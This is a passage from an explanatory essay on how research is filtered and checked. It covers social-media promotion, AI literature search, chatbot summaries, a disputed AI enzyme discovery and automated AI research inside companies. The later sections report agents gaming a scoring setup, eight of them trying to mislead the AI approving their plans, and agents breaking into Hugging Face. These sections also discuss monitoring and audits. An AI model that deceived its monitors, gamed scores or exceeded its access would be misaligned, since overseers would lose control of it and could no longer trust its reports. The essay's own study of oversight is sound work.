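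Davis had written to the corresponding author twice in May and received no answer. The journal invited him to submit a letter, which it might print later with the authors' response. He published his post on 8 June, and by 11 June the data were public. Davis then said they showed p-hacking, the practice of trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion* (Branch, Cȏté and colleagues, 2024) describes a more ordinary problem, which is that citations vary much more from paper to paper than the original analysis assumed. Correcting for this raises the p-value from below 0.0001 to 0.17, which is weak evidence of an effect.

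The criticism got results within days, but it took a persistent critic whose blog already had readers. Davis also noted that his complaint would raise the paper's Altmetric score, a popular measure of online attention that counts complaints the same way as recommendations.

### Two accounts that shared 8,000 papers

In AI research, a few accounts reached far more people than an ordinary scientist could. Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, found only two people, AK and Aran Komatsuzaki, who regularly posted new preprints to a large audience and were not mainly promoting themselves. The team collected over 8,000 papers that the two shared between December 2018 and October 2023, and matched each one they could with another paper from the same year and the same journal or conference, on a similar topic and by authors of similar standing.

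Papers that AK shared had a median of 24 citations, compared with 14 for matched papers. For Komatsuzaki, the medians were 31 and 12. The paper's abstract describes the shared papers' medians as "2-3 times higher", but that is true only for Komatsuzaki. The ratio for AK, who shared about seven times as many papers, was 1.7.

The matching was fairly good. Among 939 pairs with public review scores, reviewers had rated the shared papers and their matches about equally. But two papers with the same scores can differ in how exciting they are. If AK chose a paper for its striking demonstration, other researchers might have cited it for the same reason even if he had never posted it.

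Weissburg and colleagues tried to subtract this sort of appeal. Shared papers were 19 percentage points more likely than the others to be in the top half for citations. The team assumed that a post can't affect a paper's review scores, so that any gap in scores must come from the papers themselves. They then calculated

effect of sharing = gap in highly cited papers − gap in highly scored papers.

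The estimates shrank but stayed above zero. However, the subtraction fully removes the effect of a paper's appeal only if reviewers respond to that appeal as strongly as citing authors do. Suppose appeal adds ten percentage points to a paper's chance of being highly cited but only four to its chance of a high review score. The remaining six points would look like an effect of the post. The estimates could also be too low, since some reviewers may have seen the posts and scored those papers more generously.

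### What randomised trials found

A randomised trial avoids the problem because chance decides which papers get a post. Branch and colleagues, eleven scientists who had about 15,000 Twitter followers each on average at the start, ran such a trial. Each scientist took one journal in ecology, marine science or a related field. Every month a coordinator picked five of the journal's new papers at random, and the scientist tweeted about one and not the other four. After ten rounds they had 110 tweeted papers and 440 for comparison.

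In the five journals with download data, people downloaded the tweeted papers 3.9 times as often as the others on the day of the tweet. The average tweet led to only 18 clicks through to the paper. Three years later, the tweeted papers had 7% more citations in one database and 12% more in another, but neither difference was statistically significant.

Trials by medical journals found much the same. In *A randomized controlled trial of social media promotion in neurosurgical publishing*, the 89 articles that a journal posted about averaged 5.35 citations after two years, while the 88 it didn't post about averaged 7.09, a difference that could be due to chance. The promoted articles didn't get more visits either. According to *The impact of Twitter/X promotion on visibility of research articles*, a trial with 162 articles, promotion raised the median attention score from 1 to 4, but the median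 article had one citation in both groups. Among the less disputed results, the most favourable came from a headache journal that promoted 24 papers with press releases, graphics and posts on many sites. Those papers gained between 11% and 19% more citations than 24 others, depending on the database.

None of these trials could reliably detect a gain of a few per cent, but the one by Branch and colleagues would almost certainly have detected a doubling. So much of the gap between AK's papers and their matches probably reflects which papers he chose to share. His posts may still have caused some of it, because his audience was much larger than any in the trials and AI researchers used Twitter more than ecologists or surgeons did. He could have settled the question by tossing a coin to decide whether to share each paper he was undecided about, but no one seems to have run that experiment.

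### Why the filter has weakened

Most of this evidence describes Twitter before Elon Musk bought it in October 2022. In a survey by *Nature* the following summer, more than half of about 9,200 scientists who used or had used the site said they had cut back in the previous six months, and about 7% had stopped using it. Nearly half had joined another platform. In 2025 David Shiffman, one of the eleven tweeters in the trial, and Julia Wester published a survey titled *Scientists No Longer Find Twitter Professionally Useful, and Have Switched to Bluesky*. People who answer such surveys tend to have strong feelings about the subject, so the exact shares are somewhat uncertain, but it is clear that scientists have been moving away from Twitter.

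AI researchers stayed on X in larger numbers than biologists did, and others went to Bluesky, Mastodon or LinkedIn. Changing sites does little harm if everyone moves together, but with researchers split between sites, someone who reads a recommendation of a paper on X may never see an objection to it on Bluesky.

Automated accounts were already a problem in 2016, when Stefanie Haustein and colleagues found that they produced a considerable number of the tweets linking to arXiv papers. Those accounts mostly posted titles and links. A language model can now add a plausible reason to read the paper or a plausible objection to it, so readers can no longer assume that a person wrote the post. Such posts are also harder to count because X ended free access to its data in 2023.

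Even a conscientious human curator can't keep up with new papers. AK shared 9,171 papers in just under five years, or about five a day, which is more than anyone can check. The two accounts posted half of their papers within 24 hours of release. In 2025, NeurIPS alone accepted more than 14 papers for each day of the year.

### How an AI search tool chooses papers

A researcher who doesn't want to rely on a feed can ask an AI search tool. *Scientific Knowledge Discovery in the Age of Large Language Models* (Adamidi, Chatzopoulos and Vergoulis, 2026) surveys 34 peer-reviewed papers on language models that find or screen literature. Most of the search tools retrieve candidate papers, rank them, and write an answer based on the top-ranked ones.

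To retrieve papers, a tool may turn the question into keywords and send them to a database such as PubMed. It may also convert the question and every paper into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and look for papers whose numbers are close to the question's. Suppose the doctoral student asks whether her training method is known to fail on rare birds. Much of the relevant work never mentions birds and describes the problem as "class imbalance" or "long-tailed recognition". Unlike a plain keyword search, a good language model will supply these terms, but the tool still can't retrieve papers that aren't in its database.

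The ranking decides what she reads. One system, RefAI, combines a paper's relevance with its citations and the standing of its journal. Another, LITERAS, has one AI agent filter papers by relevance, recency, methods and quality, and a second agent that sends the search back if too few papers pass. These are sensible criteria, but each one favours some papers over others. For example, imagine a tool that gives relevance a weight of 0.7 and citations a weight of 0.3, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A new paper that answers her question almost exactly might score 0.9 for relevance and 0 for citations:

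0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.63.

A famous paper that is only loosely related, with 0.6 for relevance and 0.9 for citations, would come out ahead:

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69.

If researchers then read and cite the famous paper, its lead grows. The student sees only the order of the results, and the makers of commercial tools seldom publish the weights that determine it. Developers don't always test whether their systems find the right literature. Of the 14 papers in the survey that are mainly about search or recommendation, four report no quantitative test of this.

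In the last step, a model summarises the papers it has found, usually with a link after each claim. It can misread a paper or cite it for a claim it doesn't support. Some chatbots name papers from memory without searching, which produces many invented references.

### Newer papers or more famous ones

Kusumegi and colleagues found that AI search shifted readers slightly away from famous papers, though many people had expected it to send everyone to the same ones. They used records of 246 million views and downloads of arXiv papers, which showed whether a reader had come from Google or from Microsoft's Bing. In February 2023 Bing added a chatbot based on GPT-4, and Google had nothing comparable at the time. Readers from Bing then opened books 26.3% more often than readers from Google, and the papers they opened were about two months newer and had fewer citations.

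The references in people's own papers changed in a similar way. After researchers started writing with AI, the works they cited were on average four and a half months newer than expected from similar authors who hadn't, and had 2.3% less citation impact. These changes are small, and the launch may have attracted curious people to Bing who already read more widely than most. But the results are evidence against the fear that AI search had already narrowed what scientists read.

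Language models that choose references by themselves behave differently. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, took 1,746 papers from leading language-processing conferences in 2025 and removed the sentences that contained citations, almost 64,000 in all. They then gave six models the paper's title, the section heading and the sentences before and after each gap, and asked them to write a replacement sentence and name as many real papers as the original had cited.

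The models favoured famous papers, as Andres Algaba and colleagues had found in an earlier test. Depending on the model, the works they chose were 1.3 to 4.5 times as highly cited as those the human authors chose for the same purpose. The gap was much smaller for citations that expressed disagreement, but for those citations the models chose works that were 1.6 to 3.3 years older. The test design accounts for some of the age difference, since all the papers came out after the models' training had ended and often cited work too recent to be in their training data. The team reports that the pattern remained when they looked only at older references.

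Disagreement also became rarer. In the originals, 19% of citation sentences disputed the cited work or contrasted it with the author's own, compared with 11–17% in the models' versions. The models kept only 35–51% of the human authors' critical sentences critical and turned 12–31% into endorsements. Giving one of the models live web search made almost no difference. Another language model labelled the sentences, but a second one found even fewer critical citations, and human annotators saw the same trend.

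This matters for checking because later readers learn from critical citations that a result is in dispute. A student who reads only "as Smith showed" has no reason to suspect that two other groups failed to reproduce Smith's result. However, the models showed less favoritism than people. Human authors cited themselves or a direct collaborator in 7–10% of cases, while the models chose such papers in less than 2%.

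The two studies don't really conflict, because Kusumegi and colleagues observed people who could ignore the AI's suggestions, whereas Liu and colleagues tested models with no author to overrule them. An AI research system that writes its own related-work section is closer to the models Liu and colleagues tested. As such systems produce more of the literature, the tendency to favour famous papers and avoid criticism could become more common in it.

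### A search for 102 articles

To measure how much a search tool misses, researchers need a literature whose full extent is known. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used the literature on the Spanish plume, a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe. Schultz had already published a review based on all 102 articles he could find that used the phrase. Of these, 18 discussed the pattern in some depth and 84 mentioned it in passing.

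In July and August 2026, five AI tools searched for the articles. The team then reran two of them, Codex and Claude Code, with a university library login.

| Tool | Found without a controlled login | Found with a library login |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 42 | 82 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | 40 | not tested |
| Gemini Deep Research | 16 | not tested |
| Claude Code | 15 | 79 |
| Claude (web version) | 7 | not tested |

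Together, the five found 57 articles in the first round. Gemini reported finding 35 but named only 16, so the rest couldn't be checked. The effect of the login suggests that access was the main obstacle. One publisher's website blocked Claude Code but not Codex, and some older articles exist online only as scanned images, which a text search can't read. The tools also found 78% of the articles from 2020 onwards but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019. A user would see a confidently worded report with real references and nothing to indicate that half the articles were missing.

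The team then gave three tools all 102 articles to classify. All three recognised the 18 substantial articles, but they also classified 40% to 79% of the passing mentions as substantial. A reader who trusted these classifications would think scientists had studied the Spanish plume far more than they have.

Two experts found the tools' write-ups of the literature mostly accurate but short on insight. One synthesis claimed "absolute consensus", although the instructions forbade claims of consensus that the articles didn't demonstrate. One tool described the plume as warm, moist air, repeating an error in several of the articles that a non-specialist would find hard to catch. The original definition is warm, dry air above a moist layer.

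This is one small topic, and most people don't need to find every use of an exact phrase. Schultz was also one of the two judges and the lead author of the review used as the standard, though he didn't know which tool had written which text. Still, the tools were recent, and the access problem probably affects other fields with paywalled journals. It affects the public most, because someone without a library login has access to fewer papers.

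### What chatbots tell the public

People outside science usually want to know what a study means for them, and a chatbot can answer in seconds. Uwe Peters, who defended AI-based science against Koskinen's objection, has also measured how chatbots can misreport research. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), he and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts.

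The researchers looked for summaries whose conclusions were broader than those of the original study. For example, a study might report that a drug reduced pain in the adults who took part. A summary stating that the drug reduces pain extends that finding to everyone, including children and people with other illnesses. Most of the models overgeneralised in this way even when instructed to be accurate. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in between 26% and 73% of their summaries. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by people.

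The study tested models from early 2025 or before, and later ones may do better, although the newer models in the study tended to do worse than the older ones. The "absolute consensus" about the Spanish plume came from a tool in use in summer 2026. This kind of overstatement is easy to miss because the summary contains no false number or invented source. A reader would have to compare it with the abstract to notice that "in these patients" was missing.

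Surveys suggest that people accept AI in research more readily than in many other parts of life. In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, about two thirds of American adults said AI should play at least a small role in developing new medicines, although half were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life. Accepting AI in research doesn't mean that people would believe a particular finding by an AI, or that they should.

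### An enzyme system with a disputed history

The public often hears about AI discoveries from the company that made the AI. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic, which makes Claude, announced the first result of its new biology laboratory. According to the company's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Claude needed "only high-level direction from our scientists".

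Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 AI agents spent 21 hours searching a database of DNA sequences. They found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and picked out 20 for a closer look. One agent noticed a row of short, repeating pieces of DNA in viruses that infect bacteria, next to the genes for a reverse transcriptase and an unknown protein. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. People then did the laboratory experiments. Anthropic called the system ART and said its function was still unknown.

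A preprint accompanied the announcement, so other biologists could check it, but none had yet reviewed it. On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the United Nations Security Council that the "preliminary" finding might be a new gene-editing mechanism with uses in gene therapy. In remarks that the company released, Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" and worth investigating. By contrast, OpenAI's announcement about the Navier–Stokes equations two weeks earlier came with a proof that anyone could run through a checker.

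A few days later, Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, questioned how independent the discovery was. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a republished New York Times report, says that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched their work. In Cumhuriyet's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek! Enzimi yıllardır çalışan biyolog açıkladı*, a Turkish account of the same report, Mestre said his team had worked on the system and related molecules for four years and had regularly used Anthropic's models for the last three. They hadn't published their findings. He wanted to know whether Claude had reached the result by its own reasoning or had drawn partly on his team's work.

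The company replied that it knew of no published work describing the system, that Claude had not been trained on users' input, and that its biology team had no access to such records.

These statements could all be true, because the two sides are partly talking about different things. Biologists can check whether ART exists by looking for the repeats themselves. Amodei said that a team at Stanford had independently described a comparable but distinct system, which makes the finding more plausible. Whether the finding is new depends on which part of it is meant and whether unpublished work counts. The company says that earlier studies had identified the enzyme and that only the wider system was unknown, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. Mestre's unpublished work doesn't contradict a claim about published work, but it means Claude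 may not have been the first to see the system.

Outsiders can't determine whether Claude worked alone, because the company holds the records of Claude's training data and of what the 950 agents could see. Someone in Mestre's position has his own notes and chat history, which could establish what he knew and when, but not what the model learned from them. No public evidence so far shows that Claude used his work. An independent examiner with access to the training data could look for such evidence.

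### What a non-expert can check

Someone who reads about ART in a newspaper can't evaluate the biology. The philosopher Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) identifies five kinds of evidence that a novice can use when experts disagree: the arguments they give, whether other experts agree with them, their qualifications, the interests that might bias them, and how often they have been right before.

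Arguments help a novice least, because she may not understand them. Goldman thought she could still notice whether one side answers the other's objections. Here the company answered Mestre's concern by saying that it had not trained Claude on users' input and that its biology team couldn't see such records. She can see that it responded without knowing any biology, but she can't check whether the answer is true.

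Agreement counts as evidence only to the extent that people have judged independently. Suppose a reader thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or false, then learns that an expert supports it. If that expert is four times as likely to support a true claim as a false one, the odds that the claim is true become 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If a second, equally reliable expert examines the evidence separately and also supports the claim, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or 94%. If the second source is a newspaper repeating the first expert, the odds stay at 4 to 1. Dozens of outlets covered ART, but most relied on the company's announcement. A chatbot that draws on those articles adds no independent judgement either.

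Interests are easier to find out about. The company sells Claude, so it benefits if people believe Claude makes discoveries. Mestre would benefit from getting credit for four years of unpublished work. These interests don't show that anyone is wrong, but they are good reasons to look for a biologist with no stake in the answer. Zhang is highly qualified and his comment was cautious, but the company chose to publish it, and readers can't know whether the company also asked people who were less impressed.

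Goldman put most weight on track records because a novice can sometimes check these directly. Someone who can't follow an astronomer's calculation of an eclipse can still go outside on the day and see whether it happens. AI companies are now building up such records. A reader can look up whether an announced result later appeared in a journal, whether the company had to withdraw it, as OpenAI did with three of its 722 manuscripts, and whether anyone outside the company has repeated it. If ART turns out to be programmable, other laboratories will start to use it, and a reader will be able to find that out without knowing what a reverse transcriptase is, though she may never learn how much of the discovery was Claude's.

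## Research on AI done by AI inside companies

AI companies publish only a small part of the research their own systems do on AI, because the rest would help competitors. Editors, reviewers and followers on social media never see the unpublished work. The research usually leads to a change in the next model rather than a paper. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, point out that a flaw in this research can end up inside the trained model. Fixing it then requires retraining the model, if anyone notices the flaw. The company may also use the flawed model for its next round of research.

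### What the companies measure

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for each day worked by a person in the research organisation. Running time is a crude measure because an agent can spend hours on useless work.

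Over six months, agents still needed human intervention at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an uncertain outcome. The intervention rate is also hard to interpret, because it would fall if agents got better or if researchers stopped checking their work. As Bodkin and colleagues note, it doesn't distinguish a researcher who has understood the code from one who only saw that the output was wrong.

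Anthropic reports that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August 2026. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves the result. This definition doesn't require the person to understand the work. If the count includes work in which Claude only collaborates, the share is above 90%. Anthropic used its own models to do the rating.

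OpenAI says people still choose the research questions and decide which results to pursue. It says high-level planning makes up a very small part of what its agents write.

### How much faster Anthropic's research has become

More recent figures come from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. It interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data, including test scores of unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use the company's models for free.

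METR estimates that since October 2025 Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the figure is 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. Most of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, and if the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help.

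Employees' estimates are much higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that those using the most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that researchers working five times as fast would be enough to double the pace of progress. If that is roughly right, either the employees are overestimating their gains or few of them have access to the model. When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers in the spring, its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier studies in which people had overestimated how much AI helped them.

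These numbers matter because Anthropic has set itself a threshold. By the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one, it plans to have better protection against theft of its models and closer monitoring of its own AI development, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* In August the company reported publicly that it had not reached this point. In the private version of the same report, it said it plausibly had, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

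Readers can't settle this for themselves because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that the redactions make the work harder to check but said the details would show competitors how to go faster. That concern is legitimate, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. Outside scrutiny has already caught one simple mistake in Anthropic's assessment of an earlier model, which rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR (2026) found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no".

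### An AI that corrects other AI models

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend. In August 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, which describes an experiment in automating part of this research. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 retrained small open models to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour.

| Failure | What the model does |
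|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for a needless advantage |
| Deception | States under pressure what it knows to be false |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
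| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score. It could see what the other four had tried.

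The score came from three to five public benchmarks. On each one, the team measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the training had closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score).

A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 therefore closes half the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. Suppose a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on the third. The ordinary average is 57%, but the geometric mean is only 40%, so an agent gains little by neglecting one benchmark. The agents never saw the test questions, and a separate program rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

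For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved results on another benchmark that the agents didn't know about. The methods the team selected for further tests worked on larger models too.

The team then paid 28 researchers to propose their own methods. Each had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the failures. They had up to eight hours, and their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the best AI method beat the best human idea. For deception, the best AI method closed 85% of the gap, and the best human idea closed 20%.

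Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison because the agents could revise their ideas many times after seeing how well they worked, and the people couldn't. The AI result for each failure is also the best of about 150 scored methods, whereas people contributed about four ideas per failure, so the AI had more chances to score well by luck. A fairer trial would give human researchers the same computers and let them keep trying.

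In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours retraining an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The retrained model scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten failures, close to the 72% scored by the version Anthropic released. The early version had already received some alignment training before Sonnet began. Still, the test is close to the situation that worries people, in which one AI shapes the behaviour of its successor.

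### Whether a fix works for the stated reason

Each agent had to write a short paper explaining its method before training a model, and it couldn't change the paper after seeing the results. Another copy of Claude checked that the code did what the paper described. These rules stop an agent from inventing an explanation to fit its results, but they don't show that the explanation is right.

To test an explanation of why a method works, someone has to change the supposed cause and see whether the effect disappears. For example, nearly all the methods against sycophancy trained the model on its own answers that didn't flatter the user. Suppose the paper's explanation is that the model learns to disregard the user's opinion. A researcher could train a second model on the same answers after deleting the opinions from the questions. If sycophancy fell just as much, the explanation would be wrong.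 Each test would take half an hour of training, so checking the ten winning methods this way would take little compute, but checking all 1,601 methods that the agents proposed would take a lot.

Some of the fixes may have worked by making the models follow fewer instructions of any kind, including harmful ones. That would be a much less useful fix than it appeared. The retrained models got worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points for five of the failures, including jailbreaks and prompt injection. The program that rejected harmful methods could only detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Any one drop could be chance, but a drop in all ten cases probably isn't.

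The agents' methods also grew more complicated over time. More complicated methods tended to do no better than simpler ones from the same stage of a run, so some of their parts may contribute nothing.

A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent retrained the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. In eight, it tried to mislead the AI that approved its plans. None of the 39 produced a method that the team reported as its best. But the monitor was also a Claude model, and Chen and colleagues warn that an agent that pursued high scores more persistently could cheat in worse ways.

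All of this concerns failures that a benchmark can measure. Where no benchmark exists, people have to judge the research, and *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that they will miss the errors that matter. If a system learns from what reviewers reject, the mistakes it still makes will be the ones they don't notice. An earlier Anthropic study concluded that the hard part of alignment research is shifting from having ideas to designing the tests. If so, people would most need to understand the tests.

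### How a comprehension audit would work

Bodkin and colleagues propose examining the researchers as well as the research through comprehension audits, in which independent auditors pick a piece of work and question the people responsible for it. The proposal dates from October 2026 and has not been tried.

The auditors examine a "contribution", such as a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change in how the company trains its models. One contribution may involve hundreds of agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted its results is responsible for all of it, no matter how much an AI did.

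The auditors work inside the company for an extended period and follow its experiments, code and planned releases. They choose some contributions at random and others because they are important or show warning signs, such as very little human review. They study the code, results and records of decisions before notifying the team, which then has little time to prepare.

The meeting lasts about 90 minutes and resembles a thesis defence. The team has to explain the design, what the code does and why they made their main decisions. They also have to know the results and any anomalies. They may use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions. Different people can answer different questions, as long as someone understands each important part.

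To pass an audit, a team doesn't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because often no one in the industry can. This exemption is necessary, but it means a team could pass an audit of one of Claude's fixes for deception without knowing why the fix makes a model more honest.

A serious gap in understanding counts as a failure. The team must then stop developing the contribution, and the company can't release or internally use any system that depends on it until the auditors confirm that someone understands it. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its permission to release anything and has to withdraw affected releases. Teams can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. The company may not punish individuals for failing.

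The number of audits depends on how common failures are. If a fraction *f* of contributions would fail, the chance that *n* random audits catch at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

With a failure rate of 10%, 22 audits have a 90% chance of catching at least one failure, and 44 have a 99% chance. With a rate of 5%, the company would need 45 audits for a 90% chance and 90 for a 99% chance. A sample large enough to catch a failure can still be too small to measure how common failures are. One failure in 22 audits would fit a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 23%.

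### Volume before difficulty

Bodkin and colleagues think AI will produce too much work for people to check long before it produces work too difficult for anyone to follow. There are signs of this inside the companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". At OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays to one human workday, a person who did nothing but read would have under 20 minutes for each hour of an agent's work.

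The team examined more than 2,000 public software projects related to AI. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code that the typical regular contributor submitted almost tripled. The share of code without detectable AI use that another person reviewed stayed at about 80%, but reviewers' comments per line fell to 46% of their earlier level for this code and to 36% for code with signs of AI use.

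These changes roughly cancel out, so reviewers seem to be writing about as many comments as before on three times as much code, as one would expect if human attention were the limit. But comments are a rough measure of attention, and reviewers may have less to say if AI tools have already removed the routine mistakes. The projects are also public, unlike the companies' internal code.

The evidence supports the claim that the volume of research is already a problem, but it doesn't show that difficulty will become one later. The two problems are hard to separate. A specialist could understand almost any one of the 1,601 training methods in an afternoon, but a manager who had to approve 200 of them couldn't in practice understand them all.

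### Costs and evasions

The proposed pilot would consist of 22 audits over three months. The two auditors would spend about 1,000 hours on it in total, or around 45 per audit, and the company's staff would spend about 150, or around seven per audit. That is cheap for a company that spends hundreds of dollars a day on AI for a typical researcher. Finding the auditors would be harder, because they need to know as much as the people they question, and most people with that knowledge already work for AI companies. A failure that stopped an important project would cost the company more than the audits themselves.

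Teams could try to get round the audits. The short notice makes it hard to learn a complicated system overnight, and auditors look for evidence from when the team approved the work. But a team could prepare one member in advance to explain everything the agents produce. That might not be so bad, since someone would then know the work. It would be worse if this person had only learned Claude's explanation without checking it. Auditors may also use AI to prepare, so if the explanation is wrong, they could have read the same one and accept it.

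Companies could also weaken the process by pressing for easier grading when a competitor gets ahead, and auditors who depend on a company for access may hesitate to fail it. Bodkin and colleagues would prefer a legal requirement and auditors the company can't choose. They concede that a pilot with no failures could mean either that the staff understood their work or that the audits didn't detect ignorance.

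### Tests, AI assistants and managers

Automated tests and AI assistants let people check more work than they can read. A test can run on every new version of a program, and an assistant can pick out the ten lines in ten thousand that need an expert. GPT-6 Astra found mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in minutes, after mathematicians had told it where to look. In the alignment experiment, most of the selection was based on benchmarks. Bodkin and colleagues welcome such tools but argue that AI review can't replace human understanding until someone shows that the review is adequate. A test also covers only what its author thought of, so Chen and colleagues' benchmarks would not have revealed a problem with a skill that the team didn't measure.

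Managers have also always approved work they couldn't do themselves. The head of an aircraft company can't design a turbine blade and isn't expected to. She relies on engineers who can, on their record and on tests of the engine. A comprehension audit is consistent with this, because it requires only that someone on the responsible team understands each part. The comparison fails if the engineers now supervise agents whose work no person has read. The engineers may also lose the ability to read that work, since programmers who learned with an AI assistant did worst on questions about debugging.

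A reasonable compromise would be to require people to understand a change better when the tests for it are weaker. A company would then require an oral examination for a change to the way it detects deception in its models, but probably not for one that makes a program run faster with identical output.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Comprehension audits would need outsiders who can see a company's daily work, and some outsiders now have that access. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding independent evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Until recently, outsiders mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught problems like the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company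 Hugging Face, because these problems arose much earlier in development.

Anthropic has largely carried out its commitment. It announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR had started to receive "employee-like access". Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without the company's approval, though Anthropic can remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how its models are built. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR may describe what kind of material the company removed and say whether it agrees with the removal. These terms are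 much better than those of the separate study of Anthropic's pace, in which the company could redact anything that wasn't already public.

METR was the only evaluator with this level of access when the arrangement began. Other evaluators have less access, and some need permission to publish. Six people is also a small team. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and expected the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. The team can still do a good deal by choosing carefully what to examine, as tax inspectors do.

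OpenAI has gone less far. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the six will investigate whether models try to undermine human control during training, testing and internal use, and whether people could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. Their access is limited to what this work requires, but they may explain those limits publicly.

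Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge because the assessors don't have the same access as employees. He also notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a later, weaker promise, the voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September. His reading of the terms so far seems fair, although OpenAI calls this a first phase and could still expand the assessors' access.

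Neither company's commitment includes testing whether its staff understand the work they approve. Two auditors could carry out about two comprehension audits a week, so METR's team could fit some in if Anthropic agreed.

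## Rules and institutions that could keep people in charge

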